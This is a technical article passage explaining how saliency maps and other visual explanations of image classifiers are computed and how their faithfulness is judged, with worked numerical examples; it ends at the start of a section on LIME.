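# Evaluating visual explanations of image classifiers: saliency maps, LIME and counterfactual images

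## What visual explanations claim and what it means to check them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "boat", "horse" or "aeroplane". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, with millions of parameters that training adjusts until the outputs fit a large collection of labelled examples. Nobody can tell from those parameters why the network classified a particular photograph as a boat. Visual explanation methods try to show why with a picture. Some colour the pixels that supposedly led to the output, while others produce an altered photograph that the classifier would put in a different class.

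The demand for visual explanations comes largely from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who is more likely to trust a program's cancer diagnosis when told that it is based on the same patch of tissue the radiologist picked out. That trust is justified only if the program did rely on that patch. An explanation can look right to an expert and still be wrong about the program, and research on evaluating these methods is mostly an attempt to distinguish accurate explanations from those that only look right.

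### Scores and maps

A classifier is a function $S$ that turns an image into a list of numbers, one for each class. A colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels is 154,587 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel), and a classifier with twenty classes returns twenty. The number for class $c$, written $S_c(x)$ for an image $x$, is the classifier score for that class. It may be the raw output of the network, called the logit, or the probability that comes from rescaling all the logits so that they are positive and sum to one. The choice matters because probabilities share a fixed total, so a patch of pixels can raise the probability of "boat" just by lowering the logit for "aeroplane".

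An explanation map is an array the size of the image that gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to a classifier score. It should depend on the image, the classifier and the class. The usual display is a heatmap with red for pixels that raise the score and blue for pixels that lower it (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). The same photograph has one map for "boat" and another for "person", because different pixels may count towards each.

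*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines a saliency map loosely, requiring only that it have the same shape as the input. An edge detector meets this requirement and produces results that resemble some popular saliency maps, even though it traces outlines without using any classifier. An image can therefore meet the definition without showing anything about how a classifier works.

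### What each family of methods sets out to show

Saliency maps are explanation maps computed from a network's internal quantities (its gradients, activations or attention) or from its response to masked images. Some aim to find the pixels to which the score is sensitive, meaning that a slight change in their values would change the score. Others aim to divide the score among the pixels as credit. These usually use a baseline image, often black or blurred, to represent the absence of evidence, and the credits should add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

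LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It switches them on and off in many combinations and records the classifier's scores each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, which gives each superpixel a weight. A large positive weight means the score for the class tends to be higher when the superpixel is present.

A counterfactual image is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, that the classifier puts in a different class. It shows the user what would have to be different for the decision to change. Subtracting one image from the other gives a difference map, which can be displayed like any other explanation map. Haufe and colleagues stress that, for counterfactual explanations in general, a change that alters a model's output need not alter the thing the output is about. For example, painting grass over the sea might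 change the classifier's answer from "boat" to "aeroplane" even though the picture still shows a boat.

Unlike an ordinary saliency map, a counterfactual also compares one class with another. "Why boat?" and "why boat rather than aeroplane?" can have different answers, because boats and aeroplanes may share features that count towards both classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) treats these as separate kinds of question and criticises existing evaluation measures for not distinguishing them. A map can fail a test only because the test was designed for the other kind of question.

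### The boat and the water

Suppose a classifier has learned from photographs in which nearly every boat sits on water, and it now gives "boat" a high score whenever the lower part of the image has the texture of water. The boat itself has no effect on the score. Two explanation maps are offered for one of the classifier's correct answers. The first highlights the water, and the second highlights the hull and sails. Most people would probably choose the second as the better explanation, but only the first correctly shows what the classifier used.

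The terms for this difference are faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. The paper is about language programs, but its definitions also apply to images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly for images: the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no other. The map of the hull fails both requirements because it leaves out the water and includes the boat.

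*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches across the whole image. Both were tested on a standard set of photographs with twenty classes. On boats, the network had an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones) of 77%, close to the Fisher vector classifier's 71%. But the explanation maps placed the network's evidence on the boat and the Fisher vector classifier's evidence on the water below it. Accuracy on the test photographs did little to reveal this difference, because those photographs also showed boats on water.

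Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied the same two classifiers further in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. In some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's map gave the boats themselves negative numbers because they hid part of the water. That classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". Water was one of several shortcuts the team found in it, meaning cues that predict the label in the training data but are not what the label is about.

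This is a problematic example of a faithful map because most of the evidence that the classifier relied on water consists of explanation maps. Using that evidence to call the maps faithful would be circular. The classifier's error on the shipwreck is evidence that doesn't depend on a map. But that is only one picture, and the classifier may have failed to recognize the wreck as a boat for a reason other than the missing water. A stronger case would need many pictures in which only the water changes.

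*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that this kind of classifier will fail on a boat on a trailer. A faithful map would show the owner this problem in advance, while the map of the hull would leave the owner thinking the classifier worked properly. An explanation that looked absurd would at least make the owner suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where decisions have serious consequences.

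When a map highlights the water around a boat, either the classifier has learned the wrong thing or the explanation method has misreported a sound classifier, and one can't tell which from the map alone. Ancona and colleagues say that explanation methods are hard to evaluate because these two errors are hard to separate. They add that people favour maps that match their expectations, which penalises methods that reflect the network more closely. Some classifiers do recognise boats by their hulls, and for them a map that highlights the hull is both plausible and faithful. But the map's plausibility counts in its favour only if one already knows that the classifier works that way.

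### Why there is usually no correct map

For most computer vision tasks, researchers check a program against answers that people have supplied, such as a box drawn around a boat. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a new kind of saliency map, explains that such a box can't serve as the correct answer for a saliency map because it records where the object is, while the evidence the model relies on is internal and may lie elsewhere. If a model recognizes boats by the surrounding water, a map that correctly highlights the water would score poorly on overlap with the box.

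Asking people to draw the correct explanation map does not work either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the classifier well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. Human answers also reflect assumptions about what the classifier ought to use, but an explanation has to work for wrong outputs as well as right ones. If a classifier labels a shipwreck as an aeroplane, it is unclear what a person would mark as the reason.

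Explanations can help people without being faithful to the classifier, so measuring whether they help is not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. The system highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the silly ones, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have no connection with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the example is artificial, but any correlation between how sensible an explanation looks and whether the classifier is right would have some of the same effect.

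This leaves researchers with indirect measures. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) recommends that nobody claim faithfulness for explanations of deep networks until the lack of a known correct answer is solved. That seems too strict, because indirect evidence can still rule explanations out, and in some artificial cases the experimenter controls what the classifier can use. But the caution is fair for any claim that rests on one measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that, for language models, such measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions vary with the task and the model.

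### What "important" can mean

Even with full access to the classifier, a map would still be hard to check, because it gives each pixel a number for its importance and "important" has several meanings. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, suggest making these meanings precise by asking what it would mean for a feature to have an importance of zero.

One meaning of a pixel's importance is local sensitivity, measured by the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score $S_c$ changes with pixel $i$. A value of zero means that a tiny change in the pixel leaves the score unchanged. The derivative describes the classifier only near the given image, so a larger change to the same pixel may still affect the score substantially.

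A pixel's value can instead represent the effect of removing it, in which case zero means that the score stays the same without the pixel. This effect is $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, where $x'$ is the image with the pixel replaced by something neutral. It can rank inputs differently from sensitivity, as an example from Ancona and colleagues shows. Suppose a person's capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The second investment ranks higher by sensitivity, at 10 against 1.05. But if the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, removing the first would reduce the final capital by 105,000 dollars, and removing the second would reduce it by only 10,000. Both rankings are correct, because sensitivity measures how much another dollar in each investment would add, while the effect of removal measures how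 much of the capital came from each. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two measures also have different units, since sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input and the effect of removal is an amount of output.

The result of removing pixels depends on what replaces them (the replacement value) and on how many are removed at once. If a photograph shows water on both sides of a pier, and water on either side is enough for the classifier, blanking out one side doesn't change the score. Each side therefore gets an importance of zero, even though blanking out both would sharply lower the score.

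Under a third meaning, association with the label, a pixel has zero importance if its value carries no information about whether the picture shows a boat. This can conflict with both of the other meanings. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a two-feature example that can be restated in pixels. Let the brightness of one patch be $x_1 = z + \eta$, where $z$ depends on whether there is a boat and $\eta$ is sun glare unrelated to boats. A second patch shows only the glare, $x_2 = \eta$. The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the glare and leaves $z$. The derivative for the second patch is −1, equal in magnitude to that for the first, and setting the second patch to zero changes the score by $\eta$. But the second patch has no importance by association with the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

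Haufe and colleagues regard maps that highlight a suppressor, such as the second patch here, as a serious failing, because users take highlighted features for signs of the object itself. They also doubt that a classifier can properly be said to "use" a suppressor. Stronger sun in the scene would brighten both patches and leave the output unchanged, although editing the second patch alone would change it. But the formula does contain $x_2$, and a map without it would misdescribe the calculation. If faithfulness concerns what the classifier uses to compute its score, the patch belongs on the map. The objection does apply to a reader who treats the map as information about boats or, in the radiologist's case, tumours.

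Raskutti and colleagues applied five methods to one small network that recognises handwritten digits, and got visibly different maps for the same images of a zero. They attribute part of the disagreement to the methods' different definitions of importance, and part to how each method estimates its numbers. Because methods can define importance differently, two maps that disagree may both be faithful. The researchers recommend comparing methods in a benchmark only when those methods define importance the same way.

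### How researchers check the maps

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is a simplification, so for any method, a determined critic can find an input where the explanation doesn't match what the model did. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

A heatmap implies that some parts of the image matter more than others, and researchers can test the consequences of that claim without having the correct map. Mathematical analysis uses a method's formula to derive what its maps can and cannot depend on. In randomisation tests, experimenters scramble the classifier's parameters or its training labels and see whether the maps change. Removal tests replace the pixels that a map ranks highest or lowest and measure how the classifier's score changes. Tests against a known answer use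 images or classifiers designed so that experimenters know which pixels matter or, failing that, regions that people have marked. User studies measure whether seeing the maps helps people predict what the classifier will do or notice what is wrong with it.

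## How saliency maps are computed

Every saliency method starts from a trained classifier and leaves its parameters unchanged. The older methods come from work on convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and usually applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolutional layer outputs feature maps, which are small grids of numbers. Each map shows how strongly one learned pattern, such as a stripe or a curved edge, appears at each position. The final layers turn the feature maps into the classifier scores $S_c(x)$.

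Many of the methods also rely on backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks. In a single backward pass, it works from a score back through the layers, using the chain rule to compute the derivative of that score with respect to every feature map and, finally, every pixel.

### Gradients and saturation

The gradient map for deep networks goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but near a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

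$$S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\Big|_{x_0}$$

The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues used the one with the largest absolute value. They expected the map to highlight the object because they assumed that the pixels where the smallest change has the biggest effect on the score would lie there. That assumption would be wrong for a classifier that identifies boats by the surrounding water.

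Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, giving $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. In the earlier example of the two investments, each product is the amount that one investment contributes to the final capital. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black has the value 0, a black pixel always gets 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which alone can make the map look sharp.

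Both methods fail when a score has levelled off. A one-variable function from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, shows how:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. If a photograph contains far more water than a classifier needs to predict "boat", the gradients could likewise be near zero on the pixels that produced the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues write that gradient times input can address saturation, but at $x = 2$ it also gives $2 \times 0 = 0$.

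### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to get round saturation. Their method fades a baseline image $x'$ into the photograph $x$ along a straight line and averages the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the photograph at $\alpha = 1$. The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to pixel $i$ along the line between them, and multiplying it by the factor in front gives the pixel's contribution to the change in score.

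In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which is the whole change in the output. For an image, the Integrated Gradients values of all the pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$.

In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct change, and they advise checking this and adding points if the error is larger. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used 25 points and a black baseline. In the saturation example, 25 points give 0.96, because the slope is 1 at 12 of them and 0 at the rest.

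A linear classifier $S(x) = w \cdot x$ gives a simple check on the formula. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the integral is just $w_i$ and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\, w_i$$

These values sum to $w \cdot x - w \cdot x'$, as they should. Adebayo and colleagues print half this amount, $(x - x')\,w/2$, because their integrand contains an extra $\alpha$, and the integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is 1/2. With a single pixel, $w = 3$, $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the score rises by 6, but the printed formula gives 3. The error doesn't affect their argument that Integrated Gradients on a linear model with random weights returns a noisy copy of the input picture, because halving the values makes no visible difference once the display rescales them.

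The baseline matters much more. Take the saturation example again at $x = 2$, and start the line from a different place:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated Gradients at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of these values is the correct difference in output between the input and the baseline used. In an image, the baseline affects both this difference and each pixel's share of it, so the same classifier and photograph can produce quite different maps.

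Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal of its own. The score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and artefacts of the altered microscope could then appear in a map that used it as the baseline. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the recommendation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, but this affects the map's plausibility, not its faithfulness.

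A black baseline also has the same blind spot as gradient times input. Where the photograph is black, $x_i - x'_i$ is 0, so the pixel gets no credit however the network uses it. A black hull would be missing from the map even if the classifier recognised boats by their hulls. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists several replacements: a blurred copy of the photograph, random pixels, the image furthest from the input, or black and white baselines together. Expected Gradients averages over many baselines drawn from a distribution. For a linear classifier, averaging over baselines gives the same map as a single baseline equal to their mean, so the blind spot moves from black to the average colour. In a nonlinear network, different baselines can give different slopes, so a pixel of the average colour may get some credit.

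Other variants change the path from the baseline to the image. BlurIG starts from a completely blurred image and gradually sharpens it, so nobody has to choose a baseline colour. Guided Integrated Gradients restores the pixels with the smallest derivatives first, to avoid steep regions that would add noise to the map. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight-line path partly by claiming it was unique, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

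### Changing the backward pass

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation to show which parts of an image activate a given unit high up in a network. The method was later also used to explain class scores. It differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it handles ReLUs during the backward pass.

Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU when the network processed the image, and $r$ the signal that reaches the same ReLU from the layer above on the way back. The ordinary gradient passes $r$ on if $z$ is positive. An earlier method called the deconvnet passes $r$ on if $r$ is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both:

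$$r_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[r > 0]\; r$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four made-up cases show the difference:

| $z$ | $r$ | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row with −6 matters most. Negative signals mark units whose activity lowers the score, and Guided Backpropagation deletes these signals at every layer. The resulting pictures are much cleaner than gradient maps, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they are no longer true gradients. Wang and colleagues consider the loss of negative influences a clear drawback.

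Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends shares of the score backwards instead of derivatives. It produced the boat and water maps of Bach and colleagues and of Lapuschkin and colleagues. The whole score begins at the output as "relevance", and each unit passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the version called ε-LRP, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

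where $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $b_j$ the bias, and $\varepsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit without a bias has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1 to its total of 3. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, they receive $4/3 \times 6 = 8$ and $-1/3 \times 6 = -2$. The shares still add up to 6, and the input that worked against the unit gets a negative number.

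For some networks, layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient times input. Take a ReLU network with no biases, set $\varepsilon$ to zero, and write $c_j = R_j / a_j$ for the relevance per unit of activity. An active ReLU has $a_j = z_j$, so the rule reduces to $c_i = \sum_j w_{ij} c_j$ over the active units, which is the chain rule for the gradient. Relevance at a pixel is therefore $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, an equivalence that Adebayo and colleagues credit to Ancona and colleagues. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives this map, because darkening the image in such a network scales the score in proportion and leaves the gradient unchanged. The three methods have different rationales but always give the same map in this case, so their agreement is no evidence that the map is right. In networks with biases, their maps can differ.

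### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the whole picture. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network may depend on those scattered pixels, in which case the speckle is faithful, or the gradient may change so sharply between nearly identical images that its value at any single point means little. As evidence for the second explanation, they gradually added noise to a picture, too little for a person to notice, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives changed considerably, while the classifier still classified the picture correctly.

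Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M$ is any gradient-based map and $g_k$ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They had no correct map to compare with, so they chose these settings by judging how coherent the maps looked. The speckle that smoothing removes may therefore have been faithful to the classifier.

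SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the example at $x = 2$, the slope is 1 only for noisy copies that fall below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of the copies do, so SmoothGrad gives roughly 0.02 where Integrated Gradients gives 1. Larger noise would push more copies below 1 but create stranger images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that even ordinary settings push some pixels outside the range of valid values. It attributes part of the speckle that SmoothGrad leaves behind to these samples, and puts their share at up to 12.62%.

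Two variants combine the noisy maps differently:

$$\mathrm{SG\text{-}SQ}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+g_k)^2, \qquad \mathrm{VarGrad}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[M(x + g_k)\big]$$

SmoothGrad-Squared (SG-SQ) averages the squares of the derivatives across the noisy copies, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues note that SmoothGrad-Squared never had its own publication, although it was the default in the released SmoothGrad code. The three methods are related because the mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives 0 while both variants give 9. If it is 3 in every copy, SmoothGrad gives 3, SmoothGrad-Squared 9 and VarGrad 0. VarGrad therefore ranks highest the pixels whose derivatives vary most, which is a different meaning of "important" from any discussed so far.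 Both variants discard the sign of the derivative.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, reasoned that the last convolutional layer is the best place to look, since its feature maps respond to whole parts of objects and still keep track of where they are. Let $A^k_{p}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, and $Z$ the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted feature maps:

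$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big)$$

The ReLU removes positions that count against the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which must be enlarged to cover the photograph. They also multiplied the enlarged grid by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail, and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

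The averaging can put credit in the wrong place, as Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Imagine one feature map with two positions, where the values are 2 and 6 and the gradients are 4 and 0. The score does not depend on the second position at all. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 2 and produces $(4, 12)$, so the unused position appears three times as important as the one that matters. HiResCAM, their alternative, multiplies before any averaging takes place:

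$$L_p = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_p}\, A^k_p$$

This gives $(8, 0)$. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM values sum to the score minus the bias, and Draelos and Carin prove that the map marks only positions that the model used. This guarantee covers positions in the feature map but not the pixels underneath, because each position depends on a wide area of the photograph, often much wider than the square it covers in the enlarged map.

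Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map in many networks. When a network averages each feature map to one number and then applies a linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, so averaging it, as Grad-CAM does, changes nothing. ResNet, a widely used family of networks, ends this way, so the two methods give the same result at its last layer. In such networks, both also match the older Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which takes its weights directly from the linear layer.

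The newer *SVD-Fusion CAM* builds on this scheme. It arranges the gradients in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each feature map, and splits the table into a sum of simpler patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Keeping all the patterns gives HiResCAM. Grad-CAM corresponds to allowing only one pattern, equally strong at every position, which fits poorly when the evidence is a small lesion in a large scan. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps the strongest patterns and combines several layers.

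### Masking parts of the image

Masking methods need no access to the inside of the network. The simplest is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. A plain square covers one part of the photograph, the classifier scores the result, and the square moves to the next position. The value for a patch is the effect of removal defined in the previous section, $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, where $x'$ is the photograph with that patch covered. The size and colour of the square also have to be chosen. Every position requires another run of the classifier, and Selvaraju and colleagues present Grad-CAM as a way to get very similar maps with far less computation.

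Occlusion also misses evidence that occurs twice, such as the water on both sides of the pier in the earlier example. RISE, a method from 2018, covers many parts at once. It draws $N$ random masks $m_1, \dots, m_N$, each of which keeps some regions (value 1) and blacks out the others (value 0), with soft edges in between. A pixel's importance is the average score of the masked pictures, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each:

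$$M_i = \frac{1}{N\,\bar{m}} \sum_{k=1}^{N} S_c(x \odot m_k)\; m_{k,i}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\bar{m}$ is the average visibility. Suppose the water on each side of the pier is visible half the time, independently, and the score is 1 if any water shows and 0 otherwise. The score is always 1 when the left side is visible, so the left side gets a value of 1, as does the right. Any other region gets 3/4, the share of masks that show some water. RISE therefore ranks the water highest, but only by a margin of 1/4, and estimating such margins well takes thousands of masks. Irrelevant regions are also far from zero, so the values are meaningful only relative to one another.

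Score-CAM masks the photograph with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting change in score as that map's weight. This avoids gradients but requires running the classifier once per feature map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports that Score-CAM was about eight times slower than gradient-based methods in its experiments.

### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. An extra classification token collects information from the patches, and the model uses it to predict the class. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The weights form an attention matrix $A$, in which row $i$ contains the weights for updating token $i$. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own matrix.

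The quickest map is the classification token's row in the last layer. It leaves out the earlier layers, where the tokens have already exchanged information, so a patch's token may by then describe other parts of the picture. Attention rollout tries to trace this exchange by multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

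Here $A^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix $I$ accounts for each layer adding its output to the token's existing representation. The map is the classification token's row of the product. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* regards rollout as a practical device without a theoretical justification. One gap is that the attention weights measure how much one token receives from another, but not how the network then uses it.

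Gradient-weighted versions bring the class score back in. A common form replaces the averaged attention matrix with

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{(l,h)}} \odot A^{(l,h)}\right)$$

for $H$ heads, and multiplies the layers as before. Attention then counts only where more of it would raise the score for class $c$. Gradient Attention Rollout works on this principle. GMAR uses the size of the gradients to weight the heads before a rollout, and Grad-SAM weights the attention maps by class gradients without a rollout. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM carry over to transformers too, with the patch tokens in the role of positions in a feature map.

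*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, from 2026, tested last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on a transformer for breast scans. It did not test plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, also from 2026, HiResCAM was the strongest competitor. Much of the classic evidence on saliency maps therefore concerns methods that these newer comparisons leave out, with Grad-CAM as the main exception.

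### Which maps depend on the class

A map that is the same for "boat" and "person" cannot explain why the classifier chose one over the other. Whether a method can produce different maps for different classes depends first on whether its formula includes the class score $S_c$.

| Method | Specific to a class? | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and its variants, LRP | Yes | Pixel |
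| Guided Backpropagation | In the formula, barely in practice | Pixel |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | Yes | Feature-map cell |
| Occlusion, RISE | Yes | Size of the mask's patches |
| Last-layer attention, attention rollout | No | Image patch |
| Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR | Yes | Image patch |

Saliency maps for different classes can look alike even when the formula contains the class score. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found the Guided Backpropagation maps for the two animals nearly identical, while Grad-CAM separated them. Draelos and Carin say that pixel-level maps are too noisy to be class-specific in practice. Smilkov and colleagues, however, judged by eye that SmoothGrad separated two objects in the same picture better than the other methods they tried. They made the comparison by subtracting the map for one object from the map for the other.

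Some methods related to Grad-CAM produce maps that don't depend on a class. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in the feature maps without using any class score, so it highlights what the network responds to most strongly in general. To compare class-specific maps with attention maps on equal terms, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* averaged each class-specific method's maps over all the classes.

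### From numbers to a picture

Saliency maps display numbers as colours, and the conversion can change the impression a map gives. One decision is whether to keep the sign of each number. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest that the sign often depends on the surroundings. For example, brightening a ball may raise the score for "ball" against a dark background and lower it against a bright one. With white digits on black, however, a positive gradient indicates support for the class. Absolute values can also hide a finding. On a photograph of a retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them, and inferred that the network was responding to the boundaries. In absolute values, the edges and interior would both look bright, and the viewer would see only that the network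 had found the lesion.

The map also depends on how the derivatives for the three colour channels are combined. If a pixel has derivatives of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, it appears bright when the map uses the largest absolute value, 0.5, and blank when it uses the sum, 0.

Most displays then normalise the map by rescaling its values to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. This hides their original magnitude, so two maps with the same pattern look identical even if the values in one add up to a large change in score and those in the other add up to almost nothing. Integrated Gradients was designed so that its values add up to the change in score, but the normalised map no longer shows that total. In Grad-CAM, normalisation can also make weak evidence look strong. If nearly everything in a picture counts against a class, the ReLU removes the negative values, and rescaling makes the faint positive values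 that remain look as bright as strong evidence would.

Gradient maps often contain a few pixels with values far above the rest, and without correction the rest of the map may come out almost black. Smilkov and colleagues clip the values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 227 by 227 pixels, this gives the top 515 or so the same maximum colour, so the map no longer shows differences among the pixels that the method ranks highest.

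Maps from Grad-CAM and its relatives also need enlarging. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, one cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation smooths the transitions between cells, which produces a soft blob and determines its outline. *SVD-Fusion CAM* stresses that no weighting of the feature maps can recover detail finer than one cell. A tumour 16 pixels across may fill a single cell or straddle four, and the blob around it will look much the same whether the network responded to the tumour, its rim or the tissue beside it.

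## How LIME scores image regions

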